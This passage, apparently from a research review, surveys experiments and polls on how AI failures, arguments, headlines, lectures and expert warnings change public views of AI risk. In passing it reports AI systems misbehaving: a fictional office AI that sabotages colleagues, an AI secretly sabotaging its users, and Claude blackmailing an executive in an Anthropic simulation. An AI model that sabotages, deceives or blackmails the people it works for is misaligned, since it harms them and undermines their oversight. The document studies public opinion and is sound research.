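The best evidence against this worry comes from another of the experiments, with 403 people. Some of them also read that different states get their algorithms from different contractors and that these algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that people gave the next person. If people simply distrusted algorithms in general, that information should not have changed their ratings. The drop makes more sense if they had been treating the first failure as evidence about the second algorithm, and stopped when they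 learned that the two were different. However, the wording was heavy-handed, and participants could probably guess which answer it pointed to.

If the result is right, AI companies can easily defend themselves when a competitor's system misbehaves by pointing out that their own system works differently. Human oversight may also help them. In an experiment with 304 people, the expected failure rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30 when a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help. This is less surprising, since participants were now partly rating a person.

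*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments in different settings, in which people again generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. Its explanation differs a little from Longoni and colleagues' explanation. People seem to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes, so they expect the same mistake again.

### Crashes of self-driving cars

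Much of the experimental work on self-driving cars concerns blame for a single crash, although their longer record of publicized accidents should make them a better place than chatbots to look for spillover. The results on blame also conflict. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Joo-Wha Hong and colleagues in which 248 people read about invented accidents. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more severe accidents drew more blame. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* contains two studies of legal judgments, on fault and on damages, and discusses a judicial bias against self-driving cars. By contrast, Longoni and colleagues cite two studies in which people found it more permissible for an automated vehicle than for a human driver to harm pedestrians.

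Qin, Zhou and Zhong found in *Why human mistakes hurt more?* that human errors angered their 250 participants more than AI errors did, whether the error was minor or serious.

Spillover is still possible, because blaming a culprit and drawing conclusions about its group are separate reactions. In the second office experiment, sabotage lowered people's opinion of Ezal about equally whether Ezal was an AI or a human, but it lowered their opinion of Ezal's group only when Ezal was an AI. Campaigners therefore shouldn't rely on how angry an incident makes people to predict whether it will change views of AI.

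Polls taken around the time of real crashes at least measure opinion of the technology as a whole. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that awareness of self-driving technology had risen by about 10 percentage points in six weeks. A separate Boston Consulting Group survey of more than 1,500 people in the United States, Germany and China found no significant change in opinion over the previous year, although Americans and Germans had become slightly less willing to ride in a fully self-driving car. The news evidently reached many people without turning them against the technology. But neither survey had a control group, and a year of other news could have hidden a real effect in either direction.

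Crashes by an Uber and a Tesla later made the news around the same time. Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* reports that 60% of US adults had heard at least some news about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. Uber had been testing its car with a safety driver at the wheel, while Tesla had already put its Autopilot system in customers' cars. One interviewee thought the public doesn't distinguish between such vehicles. That opinion is consistent with a result from the unemployment experiment, where participants rated algorithms as more alike than people who do the same job (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale).

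### Which failures people already expect

An example can only teach people something if they didn't already expect it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, many of them based on publicly reported incidents, and showed each participant one. A random half of participants saw only the situation, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to think of something that could go wrong. The others also read what went wrong. In the allergy scenario, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal that contained nuts and gave no warning.

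When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27% of their answers described made-up information and 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output. They rarely mentioned malicious use or the way companies collect data, though both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that people recognize the failures they have experienced. That is plausible for this sample, in which 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey. Other Americans might therefore recognize fewer failures.

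People also found some failures much more believable than others. Everyone who read that students had used Waso to write their essays thought this very likely to happen in real life. Only one person thought the same about a chatbot that answered a request for a summary with gibberish.

The survey can't show whether reading about a failure changed people's general attitudes to AI, because Li and colleagues asked about those attitudes only before the scenario. They later asked who should deal with AI's harms, and 49% of participants named government or regulators while 47% named AI companies. But they report these answers for everyone together, so we can't tell whether reading about a failure made people keener on government action. People tended to name the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure, which suggests that an everyday example often adds little to what people can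 imagine for themselves. This is no more than a hint, because only about 20 people saw each version of each scenario.

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for scenarios. Their participants thought most of the risks were likely, whereas participants in an earlier survey, which presented risks more abstractly, thought most were unlikely. Li and colleagues conjecture that the concrete setting explains the difference. It may, but the two surveys also had different participants and questions. Half of the participants in the newer survey were also rating a failure they had just thought of, and people are unlikely to choose one they find far-fetched.

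### From a wrong calculation to a catastrophe

Even strong spillover might not extend to judgments of catastrophic risk. Someone might put the chance of humanity losing control of AI at 5%. An example of misbehavior should raise that estimate only to the extent that the example is more likely if AI is on course to escape control than if it isn't. Government algorithms would miscalculate benefits either way, so the story of Tammy Dobbs should leave the estimate at 5%.

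Suppose they think an AI secretly sabotaging its users is twice as likely if AI is on that course as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then doubles their odds from 5:95 to 10:95, or a probability of about 9.5%. This is why the Hugging Face incident could affect fears about control even if a faulty benefits system doesn't.

People tend to revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule recommends. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. Within each task, they revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy about half as much as the rule requires. Their impressions also carried over only partly from one task to the next. Participants who rated the AI 10 points more accurate than others did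 at the end of one task started the next only 3 to 4 points higher, and some of that difference may reflect optimists who rated it highly throughout. The study tested only one AI on three everyday tasks, and going from a bad travel plan to the loss of human control is a much larger step than going between those tasks.

When one AI system fails, people may come to distrust other systems more readily than they come to fear them. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. But people can refuse to use a product because it works badly, without thinking it dangerous.

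Some failures could even make a catastrophe seem less likely. Arguments about loss of control usually concern capable, adaptable systems, but Dai and colleagues found that people generalize from AI errors because they see AI as rigid and unable to learn. A reader who concludes that AI can't calculate care hours correctly may trust it less but also worry less that it could outwit people.

The Waso survey gives two further reasons for doubt. Participants tended to rate physical harms, such as injury and death, as less likely than other harms, and the risks they named depended more on the setting than on the kind of failure. The same lapse in common sense made them think of wasted time and false beliefs when Waso was helping with a trivia night, but of bodily injury when it was suggesting recipes. AI researchers often care about an incident because the same flaw could cause much worse harm elsewhere,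 but these participants seem to have thought mainly about the situation described. The nearest thing to disobedience in the scenarios was a chatbot that kept describing a female doctor after the user had repeatedly asked for a male one, which gave participants little reason to think of an AI takeover.

The sabotage story is more relevant because the AI in it means to do harm and hides its reasons. Manoli and colleagues' question about breaking the law against an authority's orders comes fairly close to asking whether AIs would escape control, though they did not ask about catastrophe. They averaged the answers with those to five other questions about bad behavior, so the published ratings don't show whether people came to see AIs as harder to control or only as more unpleasant to work with.

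## Experiments with arguments and articles about catastrophic risk

Campaigners mostly use arguments and articles about what advanced AI might do. Several experiments have measured how much these change people's views, and together they give a rough benchmark that concrete examples have to beat.

### Ten arguments and a decoy

Katja Grace (2024), of the research group AI Impacts, describes four polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Grace and Nathan Young had written up the main arguments that AI is dangerous, and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main poll.

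Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments that AI might threaten humanity. The eleventh was presented as one too, with the same introduction, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

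In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability twice, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The arguments may not have raised estimates at all. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

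The music text did surprisingly well. Readers found only two of the real arguments more compelling, and two real arguments did worse than the music text at raising estimates. Grace takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from irrelevant text. But readers may have meant that it was a good argument about music, since the question didn't ask what the text was compelling evidence for. Either way, as in the research on vividness, people's ratings of a text poorly predicted its effect. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

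Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools, raised readers' risk estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a second species or a rival agent came next. Each text had only about 45 readers, so this ranking could easily change in a larger poll.

The argument from expert opinion came last. A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, so someone who had just answered 24% could reasonably lower their estimate.

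### Counterarguments and answer formats

In the first of the four polls, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When they dropped the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose on balance. Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not, so something else about the first poll might have contributed to the drop. But a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and the counterarguments are the obvious cause.

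This is a problem for anyone who relies on abstract arguments, because people outside a survey also hear counterarguments. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the counterargument's effect or reverse the direction again. A real incident may hold up better, since critics can dispute what it means but not that it happened. This is a guess, because the polls didn't include any incidents.

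The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, in which case the answer format probably influenced the estimates more than the arguments did.

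AI Impacts presents this as a casual poll without careful error checking. It is mainly useful as a warning about estimated probabilities of catastrophe, where a change of one or two percentage points means little unless a control group answered in the same format.

### Headlines about extinction and headlines about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three much larger preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They had 10,800 participants in total, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Each person in the main treatment groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate dangers and another about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT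 rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. These effects are close to the smaller ones that Jordan and colleagues found when they told people how little the US spends on foreign aid.

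The third study also measured the same outcome on a ten-point scale, where it rose by 0.31 points, only 3% of the scale's length. The rise was significant before adjusting for the number of hypotheses (p = .04) but not after (p = .25). As in the AI Impacts polls, the answer format affected the result.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the "distraction hypothesis". Critics of extinction warnings often say that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. If the critics are right, people who read the existential headlines should rate present harms lower than the control group. The table shows the differences from the control group.

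| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the critics predict. After the adjustment, only the 0.18 difference in the first study is clearly significant, which is not enough to conclude that extinction headlines make people take present harms more seriously.

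The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which was borderline significant after adjustment (p = .051). It did not reappear in the third study, in which 4,800 people each rated every statement instead of one per category. The third study's published p-value implies an interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a real drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

These ratings are beliefs about what AI can do, although Hoes and Gilardi often describe them as concern. They also acknowledge that their capability question was muddled, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm. More importantly, a respondent can rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers and regulators have limited space and money, so attention to one subject can leave less for another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*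 (2026) similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones.

Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. That fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk was the weakest theme. It also means that the headlines changed people's views on a subject where those views had plenty of room to change.

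### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI is advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because people lose control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

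The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Participants rated the existential risk from AI on a scale of 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of people who had read the fearful article. If the four groups were about the same size, the interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 11 percentage points. People who had read the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1.

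A frightening article can shift the views of people at both ends of the scale, but fewer than one in ten readers called the risk extremely high even after reading one.

Roniger also asked policy questions, including whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Support was significantly higher after each of the three articles than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, and according to an automatic summary posted under the study, hope created greater support. But the differences among the three articles were not significant, so the data don't show that hope raises support more than fear does.

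The other policy was a six-month pause on some AI development, and the fearful article had the strongest effect on support for it. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure and an agency as a solution. The hopeful article described efforts already under way, which is a reason to support them but perhaps also a reason not to pause development.

Roniger explains the results through emotions and beliefs that participants reported after reading. Participants who reported more fear were more supportive of both policies, and those who reported more hope were less supportive of a pause. People who thought regulation would be effective were also more supportive of it. These are correlations among readers and have the same weakness as the analysis of vividness in Ward's study, because someone who already favored regulation might well report both more fear and more faith in regulators.

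Another problem, which a reader pointed out, is that each tone had only one article. Participants also found the fearful article less credible, so the articles evidently differed in more than emotion. Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and in a later comment declined to draw solid recommendations from it. The safest finding is that, compared with the control group, an article about catastrophic risk raised support for regulation whether its tone was fearful, hopeful or mixed.

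### An article about everyday harms

A media-framing experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested broader bad news about AI. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from a panel matched to the census. One group read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and the quality of life. Another read a pessimistic 405-word article on the same subjects, which mentioned students no longer learning to write. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else.

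The gloomy article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on those five subjects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, or 13% of its length. The cheerful one raised them by 0.40. The gloomy article also made people 0.67 points less supportive of developing AI further. (The published text gives exactly the same figures for a different question, on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one set may be a copying error.)

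The gloomy article affected views on regulation about a quarter as much as it affected expectations. Its readers rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did. The cheerful article didn't change views on regulation.

The large effect on expectations is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The survey questions covered the same subjects as the article people had just read, which makes it more likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The question on regulation is a better test because people had to draw their own conclusion.

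The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. The researchers may have planned unequal groups. But if they assigned equal numbers, they lost over a third of the people who were supposed to read an article, and those who remained were probably more patient and more interested in AI. This can't explain why the two articles moved people in opposite directions, since the rule was the same for both, but it could distort a difference as small as 0.21.

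The length of the message probably matters as well. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed people images and a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such message.

### The "Doomsday" packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people view AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks". They found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change views at all within one session, they gave another group a packet they called "Doomsday", the longest text in any of these experiments.

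Each packet was seven or eight pages long, and participants had to pass a comprehension test. Of the 100 people who got the Doomsday packet, 97 passed. That packet contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and a report by the AI company Anthropic. In a simulation Anthropic describes, its model Claude blackmailed an executive by threatening to reveal an affair.

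Hou and colleagues tested whether the Doomsday readers' answers changed after reading. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views on AI's impact on society had changed than if they hadn't. Their confidence in safety testing also fell. The test was inconclusive about whether their views on humans losing control of AI had changed, and agreement that this might happen dropped slightly.

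That last result is an artifact of the questions. Agreement fell in every group because participants rated different statements about loss of control before and after, and the later ones were more extreme. For example, they first rated the statement that people may come to rely too much on AI, and later the statement that humans may no longer be able to turn it off.

Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so readers of the neutral packets can serve as a control group. The table uses the published averages to compare the Doomsday readers with the 337 people who read neutral explanations of language models. Each scale has five points.

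| View | Change after Doomsday packet | Change after neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.13 | −0.53 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.22 | −0.54 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.35 | +0.21 |

Compared with the neutral packets, the Doomsday packet did raise fears about control, by 0.21 points. The interval is roughly 0.03 to 0.39 if answers varied about as much in both groups. The other two effects are larger than in the before-and-after figures, because the neutral packets made people slightly more positive about AI.

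This is one of the few experiments in which people read about an AI system acting against its users, but the packet mixes an abstract argument, an expert warning and a concrete example. Researchers could separate their effects simply by giving each article to a different group.

### Readers who already know the subject

People with settled views should be harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article on AI that avoided catastrophe as a topic, served as a baseline.

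Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not significantly, and the vivid scenario drew much the same response as the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey would usually miss anything short of a large effect. The sample is therefore too small to support Field's interpretation that experts hold robust worldviews. The results do suggest that vividness has no dramatic effect on experts.

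### What a lecture at Harvard did to the median

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

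The 20-point rise is much larger than the 1.3 points from the AI Impacts polls, but most of it comes from the answer format. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares recorded each range as its midpoint. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one, 60–80%, and any move between those two counts as 20 points. In an extreme case, one person changing their answer could raise the median from 50% to 70%, if 44 of 89 people had answered 60% or more before the event and 45 did so afterwards.

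The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 (61%) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. That 61% is close to the 65% in the AI Impacts polls, although participants in those polls read a short text instead of attending an hour-long lecture.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a lecture like this may be more open to its argument than others, or may have already heard it. Their answers therefore can't show how the lecture would affect a typical voter.

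There was no control group either. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, although the polling was anonymous. About half of the attendees are missing from the comparison, and those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been less convinced.

The paper reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise, compared with people being equally likely to move up or down. This is strong evidence that answers rose, but it doesn't show why. If more people had wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organizers could have chosen attendees by lottery and also surveyed those who missed out. This would have provided a control group, though it too would have consisted of people who wanted to attend.

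Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This pattern would fit if people with less information learn more from a lecture. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who had just been surprised by an argument might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

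An older study without a control group found large rises in perceived AI risk. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate existential risks, showed each of seven real news items to 50 Americans. Average estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points after every item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of the increase is probably real, because the items were longer than the AI Impacts arguments and the subject was newer to the public, but demand effects could account for part of it.

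### How the results compare

The table shows the main effects. The last column shows each effect divided by the length of the scale, so a rise from 24% to 25% counts as 1%.

| Message | People | Compared with | Outcome | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short argument (AI Impacts) | about 500 | their own earlier answers | Probability of catastrophe | +1.3 points | 1% |
| News item (Existential Risk Observatory) | 50 per item | their own earlier answers | Probability of extinction | +4 to +11 points | 4% to 11% |
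| Lecture and discussion (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | their own earlier answers | Probability of catastrophe | +6 points | 6% |
| Five existential headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, third study) | 4,800 in all groups | no headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 6% |
| Fearful article (Roniger) | 1,200 in all groups | no article | Share calling the risk extremely high | +7 percentage points | |
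| Gloomy article (media-framing experiment) | 877 and 1,330 | a definition of AI | Expected effects of AI | −0.80 on a 1–7 scale | 13% |
| The same article | the same | the same | Importance of regulation | +0.21 on a 1–7 scale | 4% |
| Doomsday packet (Hou and colleagues) | 97 and about 335 | neutral packets | AI is good for society | −0.53 on a five-step scale | 13% |
| The same packet | the same | the same | Humans may lose control | +0.21 on a five-step scale | 5% |

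The first three rows show changes over time, which may include effects of the survey itself, so they shouldn't be compared with the other rows. They are only loosely comparable with one another because the audiences and answer formats differed so much.

The remaining rows all have a randomized comparison group. The fairest comparisons are between the two rows for the gloomy article and between the two for the Doomsday packet, because each pair comes from the same readers. In both pairs, general opinion of AI moved more than the narrower view. Comparisons across experiments are weaker. As a share of the scale, the Doomsday packet moved opinion of AI about twice as far as the headlines moved beliefs about existential harm, but the packet was many times longer and the questions were different.

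An effect of around 5% of the scale, compared with no message, would therefore be ordinary for a concrete example. The story of the AI office assistant that sabotaged its colleagues moved expectations of AIs in general by 18% of the scale, but Manoli and colleagues asked about the same sort of misconduct that the story described. None of the experiments in the table compared a concrete example with an argument about the same danger.

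## Experiments on warnings from experts and company leaders

Most people cannot check an argument about superintelligence for themselves, so they may rely on someone who seems to know. Campaigners therefore like to attach a famous name, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, to a warning. With a concrete example, people have to trust that the event happened, but they can judge for themselves how alarming it is.

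### Credibility and self-interest

Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker is likely to be honest). The head of an AI company clearly has the expertise, but their trustworthiness is harder to judge because they make money from the technology.

Bayes' rule shows why the source of a warning matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and assumes that a university scientist would be three times as likely to warn about it if the danger were real as if it weren't. When the scientist gives the warning, the odds triple from 10:90 to 30:90, which is a probability of 25%. If the head of an AI company gave the same warning instead, and the listener assumed that company leaders would say this anyway to impress investors, the warning would be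 no evidence and the probability would stay at 10%.

Company leaders have a financial motive to warn about AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that describing AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, attributed the warnings to fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and a little ego. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* examines a similar accusation and notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction.

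But the warnings also frighten customers and may encourage voters to demand regulation. Axios acknowledges that the executives could be honest. A listener who believes they are should take a company leader's warning more seriously than a scientist's, because the leader has more to lose by giving it. Calls for a slowdown, like those of September 2026, are easier to see as honest than a warning that comes with a sales pitch. It is unknown which view most people take, because no experiment seems to have attributed the same warning about AI to a company leader and to someone with nothing to sell.

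*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science is causing unintended consequences. This might not weaken a warning from AI scientists much, since people who hold that belief already agree with part of the warning.

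A warning can also change what people think of the person who gives it. *Learning from and about scientists (2024)*, a survey experiment on climate change with 2,545 Americans, is based on the idea that people who hear what scientists agree on also learn something about the scientists. If the same is true of AI, a warning that sounds absurd might make the experts somewhat less credible without making anyone more afraid.

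### Perceived consensus

A warning signed by hundreds of scientists also shows that experts agree, which could help persuade people. In the gateway belief model, learning that scientists agree leads people to raise their estimate of that agreement, then to change their own beliefs and worries, and finally to become more supportive of action.

In research on climate change, telling people that scientists agree changes their estimates of that agreement more than their own beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change (2024)* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. A message saying scientists agree that humans cause climate change improved people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and their worry by 0.05, and the interval for worry includes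 zero. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

The only close equivalent for AI, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI (2026)*, points the other way. It reports two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which was associated with more favorable beliefs and more hope. The finding rests on a mediation analysis, so it has the same weakness as the analysis of vividness in Ward's study. The messages were also about AI's potential benefits, and people may respond differently to agreement about a danger.

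A larger obstacle is that AI researchers don't agree about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used as a benchmark, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16%. The public was more pessimistic. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities put Americans' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, and their mean at 26%. The researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline, which should have raised their estimates. An accurate report of what AI researchers think might therefore reassure the typical American. This may be why the argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts polls.

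### Polls on the extinction statement

The best-known expert warning avoids the problem by giving no probability. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

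Within days, Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 US adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favor and 22% against.

Most people agreed with the sentence, but these figures can't show whether the warning persuaded anyone. Many of the 59% may have already held this view. Measuring the effect of the signatures would take a second group that read the same sentence without them. The level of agreement is also uncertain, since a poll of voters the next month found 70% agreement with identical wording.

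Rethink Priorities had also asked about worry in April, before the statement came out. The share of Americans who worried about AI at most a little in their daily lives was 71% then and 68% in June. A randomly chosen June respondent had only a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one. This is a comparison over time without a control group. Many people had probably never heard of the statement, but the June respondents had all just been shown it if the questions came in the order in which Rethink Priorities lists them. If so, reading it didn't make them much more worried.

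The change looked bigger in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who name AI as a top threat to human survival. Both the statement and ChatGPT had just been in the news, so the poll can't separate their effects.

### Why people disagreed

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey of 1,101 Americans, in which 342 disagreed with the statement and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

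| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, but some of them might still support action on AI. Others mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to say something else mattered more (43% versus 28%).

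Distrust of the signatories is not among the themes. This offers campaigners little reassurance, because respondents were explaining their answer to a sentence, and most wrote about what it claims rather than who signed it.

A real incident could answer some of these objections better than another signature could, including that of the respondent who dismissed the danger with "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Someone who believes that AI only does what people program it to do has even more to learn from the Hugging Face incident. But no incident of that kind shows that AI matters more than climate change, and objections of that type were the most common. Answering an objection also may not change the person's mind, because, as Rethink Priorities points out, people may give reasons that they thought of only after deciding.

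### Mentioning the technology leaders

In April 2023 YouGov ran a small experiment on an earlier warning, an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause on some AI development. YouGov randomly gave 1,000 Americans one of three versions of a question about the pause. One version didn't mention the letter. Another described it and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research.

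| Version | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 57% | 22% |
| Letter | 61% | 19% |
| Letter and critics | 60% | 20% |

If the three groups were about the same size, the interval for the 4-point difference between the first two versions runs from about −3 to 11 points. The letter may have helped a little or not at all. The version with the letter added both the leaders' names and their fears, so even a clear difference would not have shown that the names mattered.

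Other features of the polls made at least as much difference. Earlier that month, YouGov had asked a separate sample the version of the question that mentioned the letter, and 69% supported a pause, 8 points more than in the experiment. In that poll, the question came before any mention of extinction, and the letter was recent news. Rethink Priorities found only 51% support the same month, using a question that mentioned technology leaders on both sides. The lower figure can't be confidently attributed to the opposing leaders, because mentioning critics had no such effect in YouGov's polling and the two organizations used different samples.

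### A scientist or a journalist

The best experiment on who delivers a message about AI concerns energy rather than catastrophe. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two warned that AI could use as much electricity as a whole country, for example because adding AI to every Google search would take as much power as Ireland. The texts in each pair differed only in the source they cited, which was either scientific research or a news article.

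The table shows how the two versions of the warning changed people's responses compared with the control group. All scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Scientist | News article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 | 2.1 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 | 0.9 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | +7.6 | +3.3 | 4.3 |
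| Plans to use chatbots more | −9.4 | −9.2 | −0.2 |

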